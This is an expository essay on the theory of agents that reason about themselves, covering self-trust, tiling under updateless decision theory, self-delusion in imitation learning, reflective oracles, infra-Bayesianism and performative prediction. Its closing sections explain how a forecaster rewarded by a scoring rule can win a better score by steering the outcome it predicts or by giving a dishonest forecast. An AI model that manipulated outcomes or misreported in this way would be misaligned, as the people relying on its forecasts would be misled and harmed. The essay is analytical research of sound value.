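Dorst also explains why a weaker principle would not be enough. Suppose Sybil and Phan are the only candidates for expert, and each is 90% confident that the other is the expert. Whichever of them is the expert, the evidence supports the other. Someone who bet as the evidence warranted could be sure to lose, even though no bookmaker had deceived them. Trust rules out this case, because learning that the evidence warrants 90% confidence that Phan is the expert would show that the expert is Sybil.

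Good's result on free evidence provides a more general defence. Dorst proves that only an agent that satisfies Trust can always prefer free evidence. He proves the converse for models in which an agent is unsure what its evidence warrants only because it is unsure what it should be certain of, and he conjectures that the converse holds in general. But Trust also implies that if an agent should be certain of something, it should be certain that it should be, a principle many philosophers reject.

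Dorst's principle, Trust, concerns what the agent's later evidence will warrant, whereas van Fraassen's concerns what its later self will believe. Trust also requires the later evidence to include everything the agent knows now. Someone about to take LSQ can therefore satisfy Trust completely and still ignore what they will believe under the drug, because no evidence will warrant that belief. An agent that satisfies Trust has reason to want a successor that follows the evidence, but it can't use Trust to determine whether a particular piece of code will do so.

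### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts another agent, or a later version of itself, if it would not prefer to modify that agent given the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent would not prefer to modify that property in later versions. Their agents calculate expected utility instead of searching for proofs. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results can be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

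The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent gains nothing by paying, so an agent that updates on the result will refuse. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10, or $45, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. An agent that updates would want to rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays, while an agent that follows UDT doesn't have that reason to modify itself.

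UDT has two versions. An agent using UDT 1.1 considers complete policies, which specify an action for every possible observation, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility under its prior. An agent using UDT 1.0 also uses its prior, but it chooses each action separately while uncertain about its other choices, so its actions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If the agent uses UDT 1.0 and thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it presses red.

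For UDT 1.1, the tiling theorem needs only one assumption, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness. It says that the world rewards agents for what they do and not for how they came to do it. For any policy π that includes self-modification, let eff(π) be the policy that behaves the same way outwardly but never modifies itself. A robot following it might, for example, only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. Policy fairness is then

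expected utility of π = expected utility of eff(π)

The proof takes one step. Every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that doesn't modify itself, so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so no later decision is left for the agent to trust. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

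UDT 1.0 comes closer, because each of its decisions leaves the others open, but it could want to turn itself into UDT 1.1 whenever it expects to coordinate badly. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that it never expects to. Their policy coordination assumption says that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then each action in it also looks at least as good as the agent's actual choice, considered separately. Policy fairness makes the non-modifying counterpart of the agent's policy equally good overall, so each of the counterpart's actions looks at least as good as the one it replaces. UDT 1.0 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

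They then criticise their own theorem, calling its coordination assumption bold and unjustifiable. It is in effect an assumption that the agent believes its decisions are good, so the proof explains little about why the agent trusts itself.

In their third theorem, Demski and colleagues try to derive more of the trust from the agent's reasoning. The agent knows only that UDT 1.0 will select its later action, not which action that will be. The theorem also requires that each self-modification change the response to only one observation, and that the agent have "faith" in its later choices. Faith means that the agent expects at least as good a result from the best action when it doesn't know which action that is as when it does. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before choosing it, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. All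 three theorems also treat self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this idealisation and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation.

Whether an updateless agent trusts its future self to act on evidence can also depend on how the predictor decides what to pay it. Suppose the predictor's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor's payment depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent uses them and pays unless the chance of heads seems greater than 10/11. If the payment depends on how the agent would respond to every possible sequence of tosses, the agent ignores them and pays regardless. Its beliefs about the coin may respond fully to the tosses in both cases,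 but its actions show this only in the first.

### A trusted successor can still be wrong

The tiling theorems compare policies using the agent's own prior. Briggs's D also depends on the agent's probabilities, and a proof about a successor depends on the agent's axioms. Hibbard objects that agents that act only on proofs also have to assume a prior over environments, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than other agents' statistical calculations.

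Suppose the greenhouse program's thermometer has been under its cap from the start, and the program assigns this zero probability. It is certain that its successor will learn by Bayes' rule from true readings, so both of Briggs's conditions hold, D is zero and Reflection applies. The program may have no incentive to modify the successor, but the successor will be just as wrong about the greenhouse air as the program is.

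The program would also distrust a successor that was right. A new version might notice the drooping leaves, infer that the thermometer is under a cap, and estimate that the air is at 5 degrees while the thermometer reads 20. By the old version's standards, no evidence could support that estimate, so it would trust the new version no more than one on LSQ. If the old version had given the cap even a 1% chance, it could have treated the new version's conclusion as evidence. For example, if a sound new version always reported a closed cap when there was one, and a faulty version reported one by mistake only once in a thousand times, a report would raise the probability of a closed cap from 1% to about 91%.

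If the gardener has kept a separate record of frosts, the program can use it to check its successor's accuracy without relying on its own model. It can run the new version on the logs from those nights and count how often frost came when the new version gave it a probability of about 0.8. If frost came on about 80 of every 100 such nights, that supports the new version's forecasts, at least for nights like those in the record, however the old version rates the new version's reasoning.

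## Agents that are part of the world they model

The greenhouse program could prepare for the closed cap by giving it a small probability, but it can't prepare for every possibility this way. Its chip can't hold an exact model of a greenhouse that contains the chip, so the program's hypothesis class doesn't include the true world, as realizability requires.

A short description of the world might still fit inside the agent, since the laws of physics may be simple. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent could know the true laws and still be able to calculate their consequences only roughly. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gave to the latest observation, and it has to calculate that probability from the hypothesis. Logical inductors address this kind of uncertainty, but an ordinary Bayesian learner still has to update its beliefs when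 none of its hypotheses is true.

### A learner with no true hypothesis

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false will, as data accumulate, concentrate its probability on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the hypothesis that causes the least extra surprise per observation, on average.

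Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or that it does so 60% of the time, and gives each a probability of one half. The 60% hypothesis costs 0.029 bits of extra surprise per flip, and the 30% hypothesis costs 0.126 bits. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in favour of 60% are

(0.6 / 0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 790

The learner is now 99.9% sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so it expects about 60 heads in the next 100 flips. Further flips will make it more certain without making it more accurate.

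Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the chance of 500 heads or fewer in 1,000 flips would be less than one in a billion, so a statistician who saw 500 heads would reject both hypotheses. The learner has no reason to reject them both unless it also checks how often its forecasts come true.

If the two hypotheses are equally bad, the learner may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the learner starts with even odds, it is 98% sure of 60% after ten more heads than tails, and 98% sure of 40% after ten more tails than heads. After 10,000 flips, the gap is typically about 100, but the lead keeps changing. The learner therefore spends most of its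 time nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and it switches between the two infinitely often.

The guarantee about experts still applies, so in either example the learner's total surprise never exceeds that of its best hypothesis by more than one bit. Demski and Garrabrant warn that little else is guaranteed without realizability. The learner's probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages and hidden variables may be very bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what. For AIXI, too, the guarantee covers only predictions. Existing results about how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

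The least bad hypothesis can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose the heater warms the greenhouse by two degrees an hour on frosty nights and four on mild ones, but every hypothesis the program has assumes a single rate. If the program heats only on frosty nights, it will settle on two degrees an hour. If its goals then change and it starts heating on mild nights, it will overshoot its target temperature. The more frosty nights it has recorded, the longer it will take to revise its estimate.

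### Mistaking one's own choices for an expert's

An agent's hypotheses can also be wrong about where its own actions come from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens to a model that learns by watching someone else. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

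The model then has to choose a box itself. It imitates the proportions it has learned, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it treats this choice as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model has gone from a probability of 0.5 to certainty without looking in either box. If it had picked box 2, it would have become just as certain of box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

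In fact the model's choice had nothing to do with the prize. Its chance of choosing box 1, q, was the same wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

P(prize in box 1 | do(chose box 1)) = (q × 0.5) / (q × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.5

Here "do" marks the choice as an intervention, which the agent brings about rather than observes. An agent that reasons this way learns from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the way the brain sends a copy of each movement command to the senses, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

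To reason this way, the agent has to know the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent had chosen, the choice would be excellent evidence of where the prize was.

The mistake is subtler when the expert is fallible. In another example, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3. Its probability that arm 3 is the best then changes as follows:

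| | If it treats the pull as the expert's | If it treats the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pull, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If the arm pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| If the arm doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Each failed pull of arm 3 doubles the deluded model's odds that arm 3 is the best, because the pull multiplies the odds by six and the failure only divides them by three. Five failures in a row would leave it 89% sure that arm 3 was the best. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each way of reasoning. The deluded model favoured a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms at first and then mostly pulled the best one in all three runs.

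Language models could make the same mistake because they read their own words along with everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. The danger is smaller when the conversation already reveals whatever the expert knew, because the model's own words then add no false evidence.

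### Teaching a model the difference

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to change how the model learns. During training, the model predicts the expert's next action, then takes an action of its own and observes the result. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, regardless of which action the model took. Because the model's own actions carry no information about the hidden facts, it learns not to treat them as evidence about those facts.

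This method needs an expert throughout training, and Ortega and colleagues consider the problem unsolved when there are only recordings. Suppose a gardener opened the vent whenever they smelled mildew, and the greenhouse program has only the gardener's logs. If the program leaves the vent shut on a day when the gardener opened it, the rest of that day's log describes a greenhouse with an open vent. The program can't switch to the log of a day when the vent stayed shut, because that day probably had no mildew. More logs wouldn't help, since the gardener's decisions depended on smell in all of them. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the recordings show what happens under the expert's policy, which may differ greatly from what happens under the imitator's.

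Later experiments found the problem in trained networks. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) uses Ortega and colleagues' slot machine and reports that a network which simply copied the expert had trouble once it had to choose for itself. A method that corrected for the hidden facts imitated almost perfectly, but it required exploration data and more training. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes learners that become certain too quickly of a wrong guess about a hidden fact and "latch" onto it. Learners that practised with their own actions avoided this.

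Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether training a model on its own attempts could correct its false confidence in its actions. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the code's settings were the same in every game. The other five varied, and only the experts knew them. The experts never needed a second try, so the model learned to predict success after its own guesses too. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the divergence between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. Further training on the model's own games, with its failures labelled as failures, reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still had to guess the five varying settings, and its success rate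 barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training data without a label to distinguish it from text by people, retraining will only confirm the model's delusions.

Douglas and colleagues also describe an error an agent can make about its own future actions. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each round. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond wins only by choosing diamonds in the other two rounds as well. If people play at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, as if a random player would take over after its first move. If it started with a diamond, it would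 always win, because it would go on to imitate winners who chose diamonds in every round.

Training the model on its own winning games also corrects this. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from one third to one half, then to two thirds and four fifths, and approaches one. In a similar experiment with noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

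Large language models may already distinguish their own words from text written by others. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with models trained further to act as assistants. The assistants predicted the next word more confidently in their own answers than in other models' answers to the same questions. A base model showed no such difference, and the effect was almost absent in assistants with about two billion parameters. A model has to recognise its own words before it can treat them as actions. But self-delusion could also make a model more confident after reading its own words, and G. and Lindsey didn't test whether the models drew false conclusions from them.

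### Joint AIXI

AIXI avoids this kind of delusion because its hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and explain only the observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter study Joint AIXI, which removes this division. It treats the whole history of actions and percepts (observations with their rewards) as a single sequence, and its hypotheses are programs that might have produced all of it. Its probability for the next percept e, after a history h and an action a, is

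P(e | h, a) = Σ wᵢ(h, a) × Pᵢ(e | h, a)

where Pᵢ is the forecast of program i and wᵢ is that program's current weight. In ordinary AIXI, a program gains weight by predicting percepts well. In Joint AIXI, it also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, so the actions become evidence about the environment. Joint AIXI then plans for the highest expected reward, as AIXI does.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses at least describe its own actions rather than an expert's, but none of them is true, because no program in its hypothesis class can compute what AIXI would do. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about those actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

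Wyeth and Hutter then consider a simple environment that copies each action. The agent receives 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0, like a lamp that lights up whenever the greenhouse program turns on the heater. They prove that for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never properly learns this rule. The product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero, so its total surprise grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total surprise stays bounded because one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies the action.

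No computer program could generate such a sequence of actions. The adversary has to choose it to exploit weaknesses in the universal prior. A working Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a sequence like that, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn well in ordinary environments.

Normalising the probabilities removes the failure. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If it gives 0.6 to the correct percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, the other 0.39 belongs to programs that produce nothing more. Normalising divides each probability by their sum, so the correct percept gets 0.6 / 0.61, about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, Joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept approaches one in every deterministic environment that never stops, even if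 an adversary chooses the actions. The lost probability in the copying environment must therefore have gone to programs that stopped, since normalising would not have helped if it had gone to programs that predicted the wrong percept. The theorem doesn't establish how fast Joint AIXI learns, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

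Another approach is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it includes the agent. This is difficult even in theory, as game theorists found when they tried to model players who learn about each other. They say a player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player always scores higher by defecting than by cooperating, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so both players can respond optimally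 and still have a grain of truth, meaning that each gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. If they also consider copying the other player's last move, a best response may fall outside the set of strategies they consider. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than whatever it models, which is impossible for two players that model each other.

Leike and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would be wrong either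 way, but the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, where random answers are allowed.

The class of all programs that can consult such an oracle contains the best response to every reasonable prior over that class. A Bayesian agent can then include agents as powerful as itself among its hypotheses. The oracle isn't computable. Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to one if it runs for long enough, but no one can tell how long that is.

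An agent may never discover the truth even if it is among the agent's hypotheses. Leike and colleagues describe two players who each show one side of a penny. The first wins if the sides match, and otherwise the second wins. The first player endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads and so wins only a third of the time. The second player could do better, but its prior makes it almost certain that it would never get another reward if it changed its play, so it never does.

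Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If every agent does this, each eventually plays close to a best response to the others. Ortega and colleagues arrive at the same method by treating an agent's past actions as interventions. The drawback is that an agent exploring this way will sometimes try actions it can't undo.

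In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) complete the 2016 argument by proving that ordinary Bayesian players also converge in this way if they know the game and play it repeatedly. They admit that it is hard to justify assuming all players use the same oracle. The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that predicts itself.

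### Agents that predict themselves

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment and learns about both. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the self-model predicts its later behavior, it doesn't have to search through long plans.

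Suppose the greenhouse program can open the roof vent at noon or leave it shut. Opening it is worth 10 if the program closes it before dusk and 0 if it doesn't, while leaving it shut is worth 6. If the program's self-model assigns a probability of 0.5 to closing the vent in time, opening it has an expected value of 5, so the program leaves it shut. If that probability rises to 0.9, the expected value is 9 and the program opens it.

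Wyeth and Hutter note that Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about its policy but not about its environment, so it can't delude itself the way the model with the two boxes did. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's actual policy was among the policies it considered, but they didn't construct a set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct such a set. They also found gaps in the argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. That argument depends on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any set of policies and environments.

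An agent that treats its policy and its environment as independent also discards evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the greenhouse next door runs a copy of the same program, which will make the same choice today. Otherwise, its vent is equally likely to be open or shut. If the program opens its own vent, the probability that the neighbour's vent is open rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) design agents that use this kind of evidence. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a universe that includes the agent, how it learns, and its surroundings. They prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with unrelated agents.

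The inference about the neighbour's vent has the same form as the deluded model's inference about the prize. The vent inference is sound because the shared code would cause both choices, whereas nothing connected the deluded model's choice to the prize. An agent can reliably distinguish these cases only if its hypotheses include the true universe, and Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure this.

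Using this evidence also changes how the agents act. Two copies of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma will both cooperate, because each takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Causal decision theorists object that neither choice affects the other, so each player would still gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents end up doing nearly what is best according to their own beliefs, but those beliefs could be wrong about actions that none of the agents takes.

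### Hypotheses that leave things out

All approaches that rely on reflective oracles still require the agent to have a completely true hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy's theory of partial hypotheses, infra-Bayesianism, relaxes this requirement. In its simplest form, each partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by the worst of them.

For example, an infra-Bayesian agent might hypothesize that a coin's chance of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6 but may vary from flip to flip in any way. It will pay up to 0.4 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket on tails. If the coin is fair, the agent won't lose money on average. The learner that had settled on 60% would pay 0.55 for the ticket on heads and lose 0.05 per flip on average.

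If the true environment fits at least one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn without making irreversible mistakes, it will eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis's worst case allows. A hypothesis is much more likely to be true if it can leave things out. The greenhouse program could specify how the heater affects the air and leave open the weather, the gardener and the workings of its own chip.

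One drawback is that the infra-Bayesian agent is cautious. It would refuse to pay 0.45 for a ticket on a fair coin, although the ticket is worth 0.5. If its hypothesis allowed any chance of heads from 0 to 1, the hypothesis would certainly be true, but the agent wouldn't pay anything for either ticket. Another is that the guarantee covers how well the agent does, not how accurate its beliefs are.

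### What happens when the agent improves

An agent that gains computing power or better code will behave differently than it did when it collected its data. Reflective oracles don't cover this change, because an agent with one is assumed to have unlimited computing power from the start. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat repeated self-improvement. Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle has the same limitation, although its self-model could include a policy that improves over time.

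Meulemans and colleagues come closer, since their universes include the agent's own learning and their agents can make accurate predictions even if the future differs from the past. But the agent's hypotheses must include the universe with all its later upgrades from the start. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use a hypothesis that leaves its later behaviour unspecified. That hypothesis may remain true after an upgrade, but until the upgrade the agent has to plan for the worst its later self might do.

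A real system that learns from its own record has a more practical problem, similar to the one in the game with diamonds and hearts. Suppose the greenhouse program has a three-step plan. It used to complete each step half the time, so the plan worked one time in eight. After an upgrade, it completes each step 90% of the time, so the plan would work 73% of the time. If it still forecasts from its old record, it will choose an alternative that works half the time. It then never tries the plan, so its record of the plan never changes. Sometimes trying the plan anyway, and training on the results, would correct the forecast. Douglas and colleagues' proof for their method likewise requires every action to have some chance of being tried at the start.

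## Beliefs that change what they are about

A program that drops a plan because of an old record never tests its forecast, but the forecast doesn't affect how well the plan would have worked. Other forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's complaint that credit scores can create the financial distress they are supposed only to indicate. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* points out that even an unspoken belief can have such effects, since confidence can help a person succeed.

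Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Let f(p) be the probability of an event once the agent has predicted it with probability p. The prediction is a fixed point if

f(p) = p

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. At least one fixed point exists if that belief changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

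### How influence hides an error

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the owner of the greenhouse sells tomatoes at a Saturday market, and the program forecasts the probability p that the stall will sell out. The owner posts the forecast online. Shoppers who expect the stall to sell out come early, which makes it more likely to. Let b be the program's influence, from 0 to 1, and let

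true rate = (1 − b) × 0.3 + b × p

Suppose the program predicts 0.8. If nobody reads the forecast, b is 0, the true rate is 0.3 and the error is 0.5. If b is 0.9, the true rate is 0.75 and the error is 0.05. If b is 1, the true rate is 0.8, and any other forecast would also have come true.

An error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many observations to detect. If the owner requires a gap of two standard errors, it takes about 3 Saturdays to detect the first error and about 256, or nearly five years, to detect the second.

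The program's accuracy has risen with its power, although it has learned nothing. Its forecast has also become less responsive. Suppose a rival stall closes, and the rate at which the stall would sell out without any forecast doubles to 0.6. With b at 0.9, the true rate rises only from 0.75 to 0.78, so the sales records give the program almost no reason to change its forecast. Someone who compared forecasts with outcomes would rate the program far above a powerless one that made the same mistake.

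While b is below 1, the only fixed point is the original 0.3, and a program that knew its own influence could calculate that value. At b = 1, every forecast is a fixed point, and the records contain no information about the 0.3.

### When retraining settles down

A program with no estimate of its influence can still retrain, replacing each forecast with the rate the last one produced. Starting from 0.8, with b at 0.9 and enough data each time, its forecasts would be 0.75, 0.705 and so on. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap to the fixed point, so the program needs 22 rounds to get within 0.05 of it.

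Perdomo and colleagues study this procedure for any model with adjustable parameters θ. They write D(θ) for the data that results when people act on the model, and define

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if its own predictions produce data on which no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on that data would return the same model. Stable predictions correspond to fixed points.

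They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model, γ is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data. For the stall, with squared error as the loss, ε equals b, and γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges whenever b is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

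In one of their examples, the outcome always contradicts the forecast. Suppose the gardener heats the greenhouse whenever the program gives frost damage a probability of at least one half, and heating always prevents the damage. After a forecast of 1 there is no damage, so retraining moves the forecast to 0. The gardener then leaves the heating off, frost damages the plants, and retraining moves the forecast back to 1. The forecast alternates forever because no forecast is stable. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

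Stable and optimal models usually differ. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast and on a feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is

½ + μx + εθx

The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2 and x is 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The optimal model still has the lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

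Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for losses that curve strongly enough, stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can otherwise be far apart, and identify conditions under which a learner can minimise performative risk directly. Doing so suits a decision-maker who only wants low losses, but someone who wants to know how the coin will land is better off with the stable model.

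### Why a score that rewards honesty can reward steering

A scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the highest expected score only by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

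The quadratic rule is strictly proper. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it amounts to a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If q is the true probability, then

expected penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures dishonesty and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A passive forecaster can reduce only the first. An influential one can also reduce the second by pushing q towards 0 or 1, and it may accept some inaccuracy in return. For the market stall, an honest forecast of 0.3 always has an expected penalty of 0.21. The forecasts with the lowest expected penalty are:

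| Influence b | Best-scoring forecast | True rate | Error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.207 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With moderate influence, the program's best forecast is badly wrong. With strong influence, it is nearly right, but only because the program has made sure the stall almost never sells out. The owner should worry most about the case in the last row, which is also the hardest to detect by checking accuracy.

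Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is some form of influence under which the only fixed point isn't the best-scoring forecast. They also show that when the influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random under fairly mild assumptions, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, the error can't exceed half the influence, a limit the stall reaches at 0.375. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

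A different scoring rule can repair the incentive if there are only two outcomes and the influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as the designer likes, but the penalty for a misreport then varies enormously with the probability. If the influence is at most 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.01, a small misreport near a probability of two thirds is penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. They prove every rule with such a guarantee has this problem. A system trained with such a rule might become much worse at forecasting where the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a two-outcome model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, though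 only for particular forms of influence.

Even a perfectly honest forecaster may have several forecasts to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. A forecaster that considered only honest forecasts would therefore have no preference between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails.

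The incentive to steer disappears if the learning procedure treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. Retraining works this way, as do some kinds of gradient descent and prediction markets in which each trader is small. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, these procedures lead to fixed points or close to them. Which one they reach depends on where they start. For the bank, repeated retraining from a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, but from 0.65 it leads to 0.9. The procedure does not select for or against a bank run.

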